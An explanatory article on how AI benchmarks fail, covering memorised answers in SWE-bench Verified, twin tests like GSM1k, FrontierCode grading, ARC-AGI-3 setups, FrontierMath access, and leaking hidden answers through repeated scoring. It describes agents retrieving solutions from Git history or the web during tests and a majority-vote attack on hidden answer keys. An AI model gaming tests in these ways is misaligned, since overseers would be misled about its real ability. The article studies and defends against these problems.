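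The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorization. Gemini was given only the ID number of the username task and returned the bug, the changed symbol and the line numbers of the fix, which is hard to explain without memorization. GPT-5.2 was given part of a report about missing usernames and wrote the exact new line of code, including a check for missing passwords that wasn't in the hint. Claude's example is weaker because, although the model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, the fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the code that every model receives at the start. The quotation shows that Claude had learned the project's source code, but it doesn't prove that Claude had memorized the fix.

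OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measures this with a similar test, in which human experts revealed a report piece by piece and judged what the model could add. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled actual code from the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%.

The larger figure seems to include cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows Django could often do. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a comparison by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on material outside it. General knowledge and guessing may therefore explain much of this kind of recall, so the 18% is better evidence of memorised answers.

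OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the test, since Anthropic's models held first place when it did. But anyone can check the examples OpenAI published, and Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reached a similar verdict. By September 2026, its *SWE-bench Verified* page labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

### Why hiding the tasks would not have been enough

Contamination usually raises scores because the model has already seen the answers, while faulty grading usually lowers them, for example by rejecting a correct fix that uses the wrong function name. Together they can produce a false ranking. Suppose 16 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have unfair tests, and two equally skilled models each solve 80 of the 84 fair tasks. If one model has also memorized the developers' fixes for ten of the unfair tasks, it scores 90% and the other scores 80%.

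Hidden tasks would have removed most of that lead, but both models would still have failed unfair tests. The history of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, is good evidence that recall and unfair tests are separate problems. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended it as a replacement, partly because the same interrogation method had found fewer and milder cases of recall. No model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

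OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of the replacement. After investigations by AI agents, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken. Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, as before, while others were loose enough to pass an incomplete fix. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

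Passing fair tests doesn't make a fix acceptable either. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review fixes for 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The fixes had all passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Code that works can still be clumsy or inconsistent with the rest of a project.

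### Three ways to measure contamination

Recall tests check whether a model produces details that the prompt didn't contain, such as the line numbers that Gemini produced. They can prove that a model has seen the material before, but a negative result proves little, because a different question might have elicited the details. They also don't measure how much memorization raised the score. OpenAI says that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure.

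*Cross-Context Verification* proposes a variation on this method. A model attempts the same task in several separate sessions, and near-identical answers suggest that it is reproducing a memorized answer. The method needs no access to the training data, but it would work poorly on the username bug because almost any competent programmer would change the same symbol.

A second approach compares tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. For example, a model might solve 60% of the earlier tasks and 45% of the later ones. The later tasks might be harder, so the comparison also needs models whose training data included neither group. If those models score 5 points lower on the later tasks, difficulty explains about 5 of the 15 points, and the other 10 are probably due to contamination.

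LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, which makes it possible to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its release. In the 2024 paper introducing the benchmark, Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after the models' release, while the scores of some other companies' models stayed fairly steady.

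SWE-bench Verified no longer allows this comparison, because all its tasks date from 2023 or earlier, before the training cutoff of any current model. The original SWE-bench paper reported that difficulty was unrelated to a task's date, but it tested the models of 2023, which solved very few of the tasks. Later work cited this finding as a sign that contamination had little effect, according to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025). The finding does not show whether contamination affects models that solve nearly all of the tasks and can reproduce some of the answers from memory.

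### GSM8K and its twin

The third approach is to write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. The best-known example involves GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 maths word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 leading models were solving more than 90% of its test questions, which had been online for years.

Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, described the twin, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote its roughly 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The team matched GSM1k to the original on how many problems people could solve, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were, and kept the new problems private at first.

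If a model has only learned arithmetic, it should do equally well on both sets. If it has memorised GSM8K, it should do worse on the new one:

contamination estimate = score on the old test − score on the new test

GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions and its twin has about 1,200, so a model that scores around 80% on both could show a gap of up to 3 points by chance. The paper's first version reported gaps of up to 13 points, and its revised version up to 8. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new questions at almost every size. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap.

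The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate GSM8K's questions word for word, and the more likely models tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the gap, but developers may also have trained some models on large numbers of similar problems, which would produce a gap even without leaked questions. Even the models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems, so they had real ability that contamination had exaggerated.

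In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the variants, although changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

Researchers at MIT then found that GSM8K had a grading problem too. For a cleaned version, GSM8K-Platinum (2025), they removed 110 of the 1,319 test questions as faulty or ambiguous and corrected ten answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 3.1 405B had each made 45 apparent errors on the original test. On the cleaned test, Claude made two and Llama made 17. The faulty questions had obscured a large difference between the models. A twin test would not have revealed this, because a bad answer key lowers every model's score on the old test.

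Writing a new set of problems to match SWE-bench Verified would take far more work than writing a matching set of math word problems. A teacher can write a word problem in a few minutes, but a realistic bug needs a large working program around it and tests that accept every correct fix.

### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Answers in the training data | Answers found during the test | Unfair tests |
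|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying string | Helps if developers filter for it | No effect | No effect |
| Regularly replaced tasks | Helps while the tasks are new | Helps if no fix is online yet | No effect |
| Private code | Helps until it leaks | Helps | No effect |
| No internet access during the test | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Grading criteria written for the test | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

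An identifying string, also called a canary string, is a long random code that a benchmark's organisers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can recite the code, its developer probably failed to remove all of those files.

The system is voluntary and can fail even when developers mean to follow it. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) says that parts of BIG-bench, a benchmark with an identifying string, were mixed into the training data by mistake. A string also protects only the files that contain it, so putting one in SWE-bench's files would not have protected the same bug reports and fixes on Django's public pages.

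Replacing tasks regularly doesn't require developers' cooperation. It takes little work when someone else keeps writing new tasks, as with programming contests. But real bug reports need screening, and OpenAI's reviewers rejected about two thirds of those they screened. At that rate, 50 new tasks a month would require about 160 candidates and, with three reviewers each, nearly 500 reviews. The organiser would also have to work out whether a lower score in a given month meant a weaker model or harder tasks.

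Private code is safer because only the company that owns it can train on it. SWE-Bench Pro has both public tasks and tasks from start-ups' private programs. In Scale AI's 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks and about 18% of the private ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the private programs may also have been harder or less conventional, and outsiders can't inspect them to check.

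A developer can also remove the suspect tasks itself. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a later set of coding benchmarks, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline numbers. Such screening is better than ignoring the problem, but it lets each developer choose which of its own successes to discount. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that the leaderboards should do this work, and that each should publish its audits, its checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

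### Looking up the answer

A model with no memory of a fix may still be able to find it during the test. SWE-bench's projects use Git, which records every change to the code. If the test folder contains the full record, the model can retrieve the developers' fix with a few commands. A model with internet access can also look it up on GitHub.

Epoch AI therefore runs the benchmark offline and deletes every entry in the record made after the bug report. This is simple and effective, but it makes the test less like real work, in which programmers look things up all the time. Working offline also isn't always practical. The software that runs *SWE Atlas* needs an internet connection for some agents, and the paper recommends that future versions do without one.

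According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, that version of Cognition's benchmark allowed ordinary internet use but gave a score of zero to any run that had consulted a source containing the solution. This rule is fairer to agents that only read documentation, but it requires a person or program to correctly determine whether each run consulted such a source.

### Grading like a maintainer

FrontierCode is also the most thorough attempt so far to fix the grading. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and makes its own models. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks in the first version, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would accept it. An answer that fails any blocker scores zero. Other answers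 earn points for each criterion they meet, including criteria for style.

Several of the checks address faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. If a model gives a function a different name from the one the tests expect, a language model can adjust the tests to match, so the fix that failed because it lacked `get_annotation` could pass. Each task's author also tries to write a bad solution that passes and an unusual but valid one that fails, then corrects the criteria. When a model writes its own tests, the grading software runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail.

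Lu and colleagues report that these checks cut errors by 81%, but they describe the figure in two different ways. In one place it is a reduction in wrongly accepted answers compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another a reduction in all grading errors compared with "other leading benchmarks". The post doesn't include enough information for outsiders to check either claim.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, uses larger tasks from more projects and has 43% more blockers. It separates the leading models much better than version 1.1. The eight models Cognition lists for both versions scored 43.9% to 54.6% on version 1.1 and 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, so the new version doesn't seem to favour its maker.

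Many of these tasks still come from public projects, but in 80% of them Cognition's reference solution differs from the fix that the project adopted, often because reviewers found mistakes in the original. A model that reproduces the public fix from memory may therefore fail. The 80% figure doesn't measure how large the differences are, and where the correction is small, most of the memorised fix would still be useful.

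FrontierCode also deliberately tests for things that the instructions leave out. If a report describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a good answer fixes both. OpenAI called something similar a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for work that the report hadn't mentioned. The difference is whether a careful programmer could have worked out the requirement from the code. They could find a second copy of a bug that way, but not the exact wording of a future warning.

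Some cases fall in between. One task in the first version asks for a new function to print warnings everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because a later change to the function could split the message, so the answer scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted the code and left a comment.

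OpenAI and Epoch AI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its public tasks. Outsiders can't easily judge how many of FrontierCode's blockers are debatable, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI rates FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

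## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: hidden items and published scores

ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles and games, and FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Both have relied on hidden items for longer than FrontierCode has. People design both tests, and a program marks the answers.

### What secrecy protects

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which they can't do if their solutions are in its training data.

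The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with small turn-based games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The foundation divides the games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Use |
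|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | The official leaderboard |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners | The prize contest |

Many leading models run only on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games there to test them. ARC Prize's testing policy requires these companies to agree not to keep any data. ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak, and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

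That comparison is hard to interpret. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper described the public games as easier than the hidden ones for both people and models, but the policy now describes them as harder than the semi-private games. When ARC Prize checks an outside submission, it accepts a score difference of up to 15 points between the two sets, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

Hiding the games keeps their solutions secret, but developers can still train models on the format. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt didn't explain the colour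 code or name the benchmark. The model had probably trained on ARC-AGI material, but this isn't evidence that it had seen hidden puzzles.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones and gave developers fewer examples to imitate. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for each public one.

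### From under 1% to 100%

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs, compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (actions a typical successful player needs / actions the model needs)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt if it goes beyond that. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15.

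At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5%. The formula is severe, so a model can score this low despite some success. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, with three times as many actions as a person, would score 1/15 × (1/3)², or 0.7%. The human result of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might well fail at some of them.

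ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the adapted setup uses memory features that a company built for its own models. The July scores below come from The Decoder, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the standard-setup scores come from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

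| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page lists scores from both setups in a single column, including GPT-5.6's 7.78% on the standard setup and GPT-6's 99.95% on the adapted one. Anyone comparing these two scores would overestimate the progress between the models. The setup also changes which model scores highest, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points on the standard setup but trails it by about 2 on the adapted one.

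### Ability, practice or setup?

On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. At a low level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. Much of what held it back was therefore the loss of its earlier reasoning. At the highest level, the adapted run was also cheaper, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000. (Both exceed the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's own policy.)

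There is a good case for counting the adapted score, because the memory features contain no hints about the games and human players also remember what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage without such help, and that only a shared setup allows a fair comparison between companies. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers different settings acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

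Software designed around particular games deserves less credit. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build setups using three public games, then tested those setups on other games. One setup, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The high score depended heavily on a strategy that people had supplied.

The adapted setup can't explain why the best score on the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. The scoring formula exaggerates the improvement, because a model that goes from four times as many actions as a person to twice as many gains 19 points on a level, and gains another 75 if it then matches the person. But the models did improve a great deal. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which it could hardly have done by trying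 moves at random.

It is harder to say how much practice contributed. Companies don't have to tell ARC Prize what they trained on, and they have had 25 public games to imitate since March. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%) but very differently on ARC-AGI-3 (2.6% and 72.4%). Anthropic may have trained its model more on games, or on long tasks of any kind. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores may also come from different setups.

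A model that has learned from practice to test each control and guess at the goal has gained a real skill, but it is narrower than the ability to learn anything. Testers could measure how narrow the skill is by changing the screen, the controls and the kinds of goal and seeing how far scores fall. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but does not regard it as proof of general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

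### Who could see FrontierMath

A hidden test also depends on trust in the people who hold the items. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. Each problem typically takes a specialist hours to solve, and sometimes days, and has an answer that a program can check. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. In January, an Epoch AI contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding. Some wrote problems under strict secrecy rules, such as a ban on discussing them by email, while OpenAI had access to the finished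 problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI was still finalising this held-out set, so it hadn't been ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test.

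Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune. Epoch AI did need permission to name OpenAI in public, but it acknowledged that it could have told all its contributors that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people who commented on the post pointed out that OpenAI could still run every experimental model on the problems and keep whichever training method did best, which its rivals couldn't do. The comments don't establish that OpenAI did this.

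### What the held-out problems show

If access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see than on the others. Epoch AI published this comparison for two of the models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the benchmark's hardest group of problems.

| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
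|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded from the first result that there was no evidence of overfitting, which would mean that the score reflected these particular problems more than mathematical ability. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that there was no overfitting. Seeing solutions shouldn't make a model worse, so the unseen Tier 4 problems were probably easier, and that difference could hide some benefit from access. On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI had seen, but the gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so access may have given no advantage or a substantial one.

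Epoch AI could separate the effect of access from that of difficulty by giving the same two groups of problems to models from other companies. If Anthropic's and Google's models also scored 30 points higher on the unseen Tier 4 problems, difficulty would explain the whole gap.

Even when a problem is kept secret, the mathematics needed to solve it may already be published. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

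Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Few outsiders could have noticed the mistakes because only 12 problems are now public, whereas anyone could have found the faults in GSM8K or SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the remaining 338 problems.

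OpenAI's access can't be the main reason for today's high scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the table when the second version came out, and Anthropic did not have that access. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test can no longer separate the best models.

Epoch AI's next benchmark does not need secrecy, because it uses problems that nobody has solved and so had no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selects 68 of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed on a public website. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Once somebody publishes a solution,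 though, it may end up in the training data of later models.

### How scores leak answers

A developer can learn about hidden test items from their scores. For example, suppose a test has five yes-or-no questions and the organiser reports the score of every answer sheet. A developer fills in three sheets, tossing a coin for each answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Score |
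|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Sheet 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Sheet 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Sheet 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Majority answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

All three sheets scored above chance, so each matches the hidden answers on more than half the questions. A sheet made up of the majority answer to each question cancels some of their errors and scores 4, even though the developer knows nothing about the subject.

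Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this attack in *The Ladder*. Suppose the test has n questions and the developer submits k random sheets. About half of them beat chance, and on average those get about 0.4√n more questions right than half. The correct answer to each question therefore receives slightly more than half of their votes. With more sheets, the majority finds it more reliably:

expected score of the majority ≈ Φ(0.56 × √(k/n))

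Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the Llama 4 calculation. When the gain over the 50% expected from guessing is small, it is roughly 22 × √(k/n) percentage points.

| Questions on the test | Score after 20 sheets | Score after 100 sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 52% |

Four times as many submissions double the gain, and a test with ten times as many questions takes ten times as many submissions for the same gain. The developer would still score 50% on new questions. If the organiser reports exact scores, a developer can also change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all the answers to a 100-question test in about 100 submissions.

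This attack wouldn't work directly on ARC-AGI or FrontierMath. Random guesses almost never produce a complete grid, a winning series of moves or the answer to a research problem, so there would be no above-chance answer sheets to combine. But developers can still tune a model to its scores. Picking the best result each time, as with Llama 4's private variants, brings in some luck, which can add up over many rounds. ARC Prize tries to limit this by telling companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool. OpenAI could run such tests on most of FrontierMath without anyone's permission because it already had the solutions.

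### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed a rule, called the Ladder, that gives away much less. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 percentage points, and remembers the best score it has published for a developer. When a new submission arrives:

- if its score beats the old best by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step;
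- otherwise, the organiser shows the old best again.

On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, random answer sheets typically score within about 1.6 points of 50%, and fewer than one in a thousand would score above 55%. A developer who starts from a published score of 50% and submits 100 random sheets will therefore usually get the same reply every time. The majority trick then fails because the developer can't tell which sheets scored slightly above chance.

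Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score then grows very slowly with the number of submissions. With a suitable step, it is at most of the order of:

(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

Even a million submissions add little error, because the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the best score so far, not of every submission's score. It holds even when developers choose each new submission based on earlier replies.

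The rule can hurt honest developers, because a 5-point step would hide a real improvement of 3 points. A second version of the Ladder therefore sets the step from the data, requiring each improvement to exceed the statistical noise in the comparison. When Blum and Hardt applied it to past submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, the ranking of the leading entries hardly changed. ARC Prize does roughly the opposite, publishing many ARC-AGI-3 scores to a hundredth of a point on its results page.

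### What happened in real contests

Kaggle's competitions show how much damage repeated scoring does in practice. Kaggle usually splits the hidden items in two, showing entrants their scores on one part throughout the contest and using the other part for the final ranking. If entrants had tuned their models to the visible scores, those scores should be clearly higher than the final ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In most competitions, entries that did well on the visible part did about as well on the final part. The clearest exceptions tended to have small test sets, or visible and final parts that differed in kind.

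Blum and Hardt's calculation was for a determined attacker, while Roelofs and colleagues measured what ordinary entrants did. Most entrants were trying to build a better model and usually submitted variations on an approach that already worked, which reveals far less about the hidden answers than random answer sheets do. They also made a limited number of attempts. In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, hosted by Kaggle, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten per team, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best entry scored 24% on the private puzzles.

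The result is reassuring for a large test with sensible limits on submissions, but less so for one with 55 games or 20 held-out problems, especially if a company with a lot at stake can test many versions of its model. A second, unused set of items would show whether scores had drifted, as Kaggle's does. ARC Prize has such a set in its fully private games, but sending them to companies' servers would make them only semi-private.

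### Private items, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that organisers keep a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) private and publish its design, meaning an account of what the test is meant to measure and evidence that it does.

Their model is the SAT, an American test for university applicants. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so outsiders can judge whether the test is useful without seeing them. AI benchmarks rarely come with comparable evidence. A study of whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict how quickly models learn unfamiliar office software, for example, would be more useful for judging the scores' value than reporting them more precisely.

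Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT because a student forgets most of the questions, while an AI company could store every question its model receives. They recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting access to them.

Economic theory gives some support to hiding part of a test. Truong and colleagues describe one model in which an employer can get workers to spread their effort across all measures by not telling them which will count most. In other models, secrecy backfires, for instance when only some groups can pool what they learn about a hidden rule. A large AI company that tests dozens of versions would have the same kind of advantage over a small one.

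The proposal goes too far in treating the scoring rule as something to hide. Truong and colleagues argue that Arena's public formula encourages developers to optimise for it, but readers need the formula to interpret a score. If ARC-AGI-3's formula were secret, nobody outside the foundation could know that a model might finish the first level of every game and still score under 1%.

The main objection to hidden items is that outsiders can't check them. Truong and colleagues discuss SEAL, a group of leaderboards for which Scale AI tests models on its own unpublished questions. Scale describes its methods, but researchers can't rerun the tests, study particular mistakes or confirm that no model has seen the questions. Scale also sells training data, which could resemble its tests. Supporters of full openness would publish everything and keep adding new items, while supporters of full secrecy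 consider reproducibility less important than a test that no model has seen.

FrontierMath's history supports the objection. More than two fifths of its problems needed correcting or removing, and even a good public description of the benchmark wouldn't have revealed this, because the faults were in the problems themselves. An organiser could let independent experts inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 40% of the problems were faulty, a sample of ten would include at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time, though the experts would still have to recognise it. The organiser could also publish retired items, which would let everyone check the old scores without exposing the new test.

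Neither measure would have revealed OpenAI's role. To reveal it, the published design would have to state who paid for the items, who owns them and who can see the solutions.

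## Sixty benchmarks compared: what predicts how long one stays useful

Scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly even though most of the items were hidden. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 benchmarks to find out what makes one last. Most of the paper's 37 authors work at universities, though one is at Scale AI and one at Cohere.

### Choosing the sixty

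The team read 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The team kept those that appeared in at least five reports, consisted only of text, and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and reasonably current results for several models. It added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then filled gaps with others, including tests in several languages.

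The final list includes GSM8K, SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, but not Arena, HealthBench or GDPval. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to more than nine years. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each one, such as its age, size, who wrote the questions and whether those were public. A second person reviewed every entry.

The five-report rule favours tests that developers kept using. A benchmark that saturated within months and disappeared from the reports would not have qualified, so the study provides little evidence about the shortest-lived tests.

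### Putting a number on saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the maximum possible score. If the scores are alike but not close to the maximum, they call it stagnant. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, as happened with the first version of ARC-AGI.

Their saturation index, S, compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

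SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, SE is the standard error of the gap, and m is the number of items that count. S is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

The unusual step is the choice of m. By default the index uses the square root of the number of items, to keep the result from depending too heavily on a test's size. Suppose the best model gets 94% on a test with 198 items and the fifth gets 91%. The square root of 198 is about 14, so:

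SE = √(0.94 × 0.06/14.07 + 0.91 × 0.09/14.07) ≈ 0.099

R = 0.03/0.099 ≈ 0.30

S = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.91

If all 198 items count, SE falls to 0.026, R rises to 1.14 and S drops to 0.28. The study labels an index of at least 0.9 "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything less "very low". The same scores can therefore be labelled "very high" or "low" saturation, depending on how many items are counted.

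With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top category.

Some of those 29 may only be stagnant. The index is calculated using the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't show whether higher scores are possible. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. The best models scored 98 to 99% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but its index was lower, at 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice.

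### Why so few benchmarks kept their category

When the team counted all the items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks, or 11 of the 60, stayed in the same category. The formula explains why. R² is proportional to m, so replacing √n with n multiplies R² by √n, which means that:

S with all items = (S by default)^√n

Raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it much smaller, and the power grows with the size of the test. For the 198-item example, 0.9125 to the power of 14.07 is about 0.28. The table shows the same calculation for the five benchmarks the paper describes in detail.

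| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index by default | Index if all items count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | Under 0.001 (very low) |
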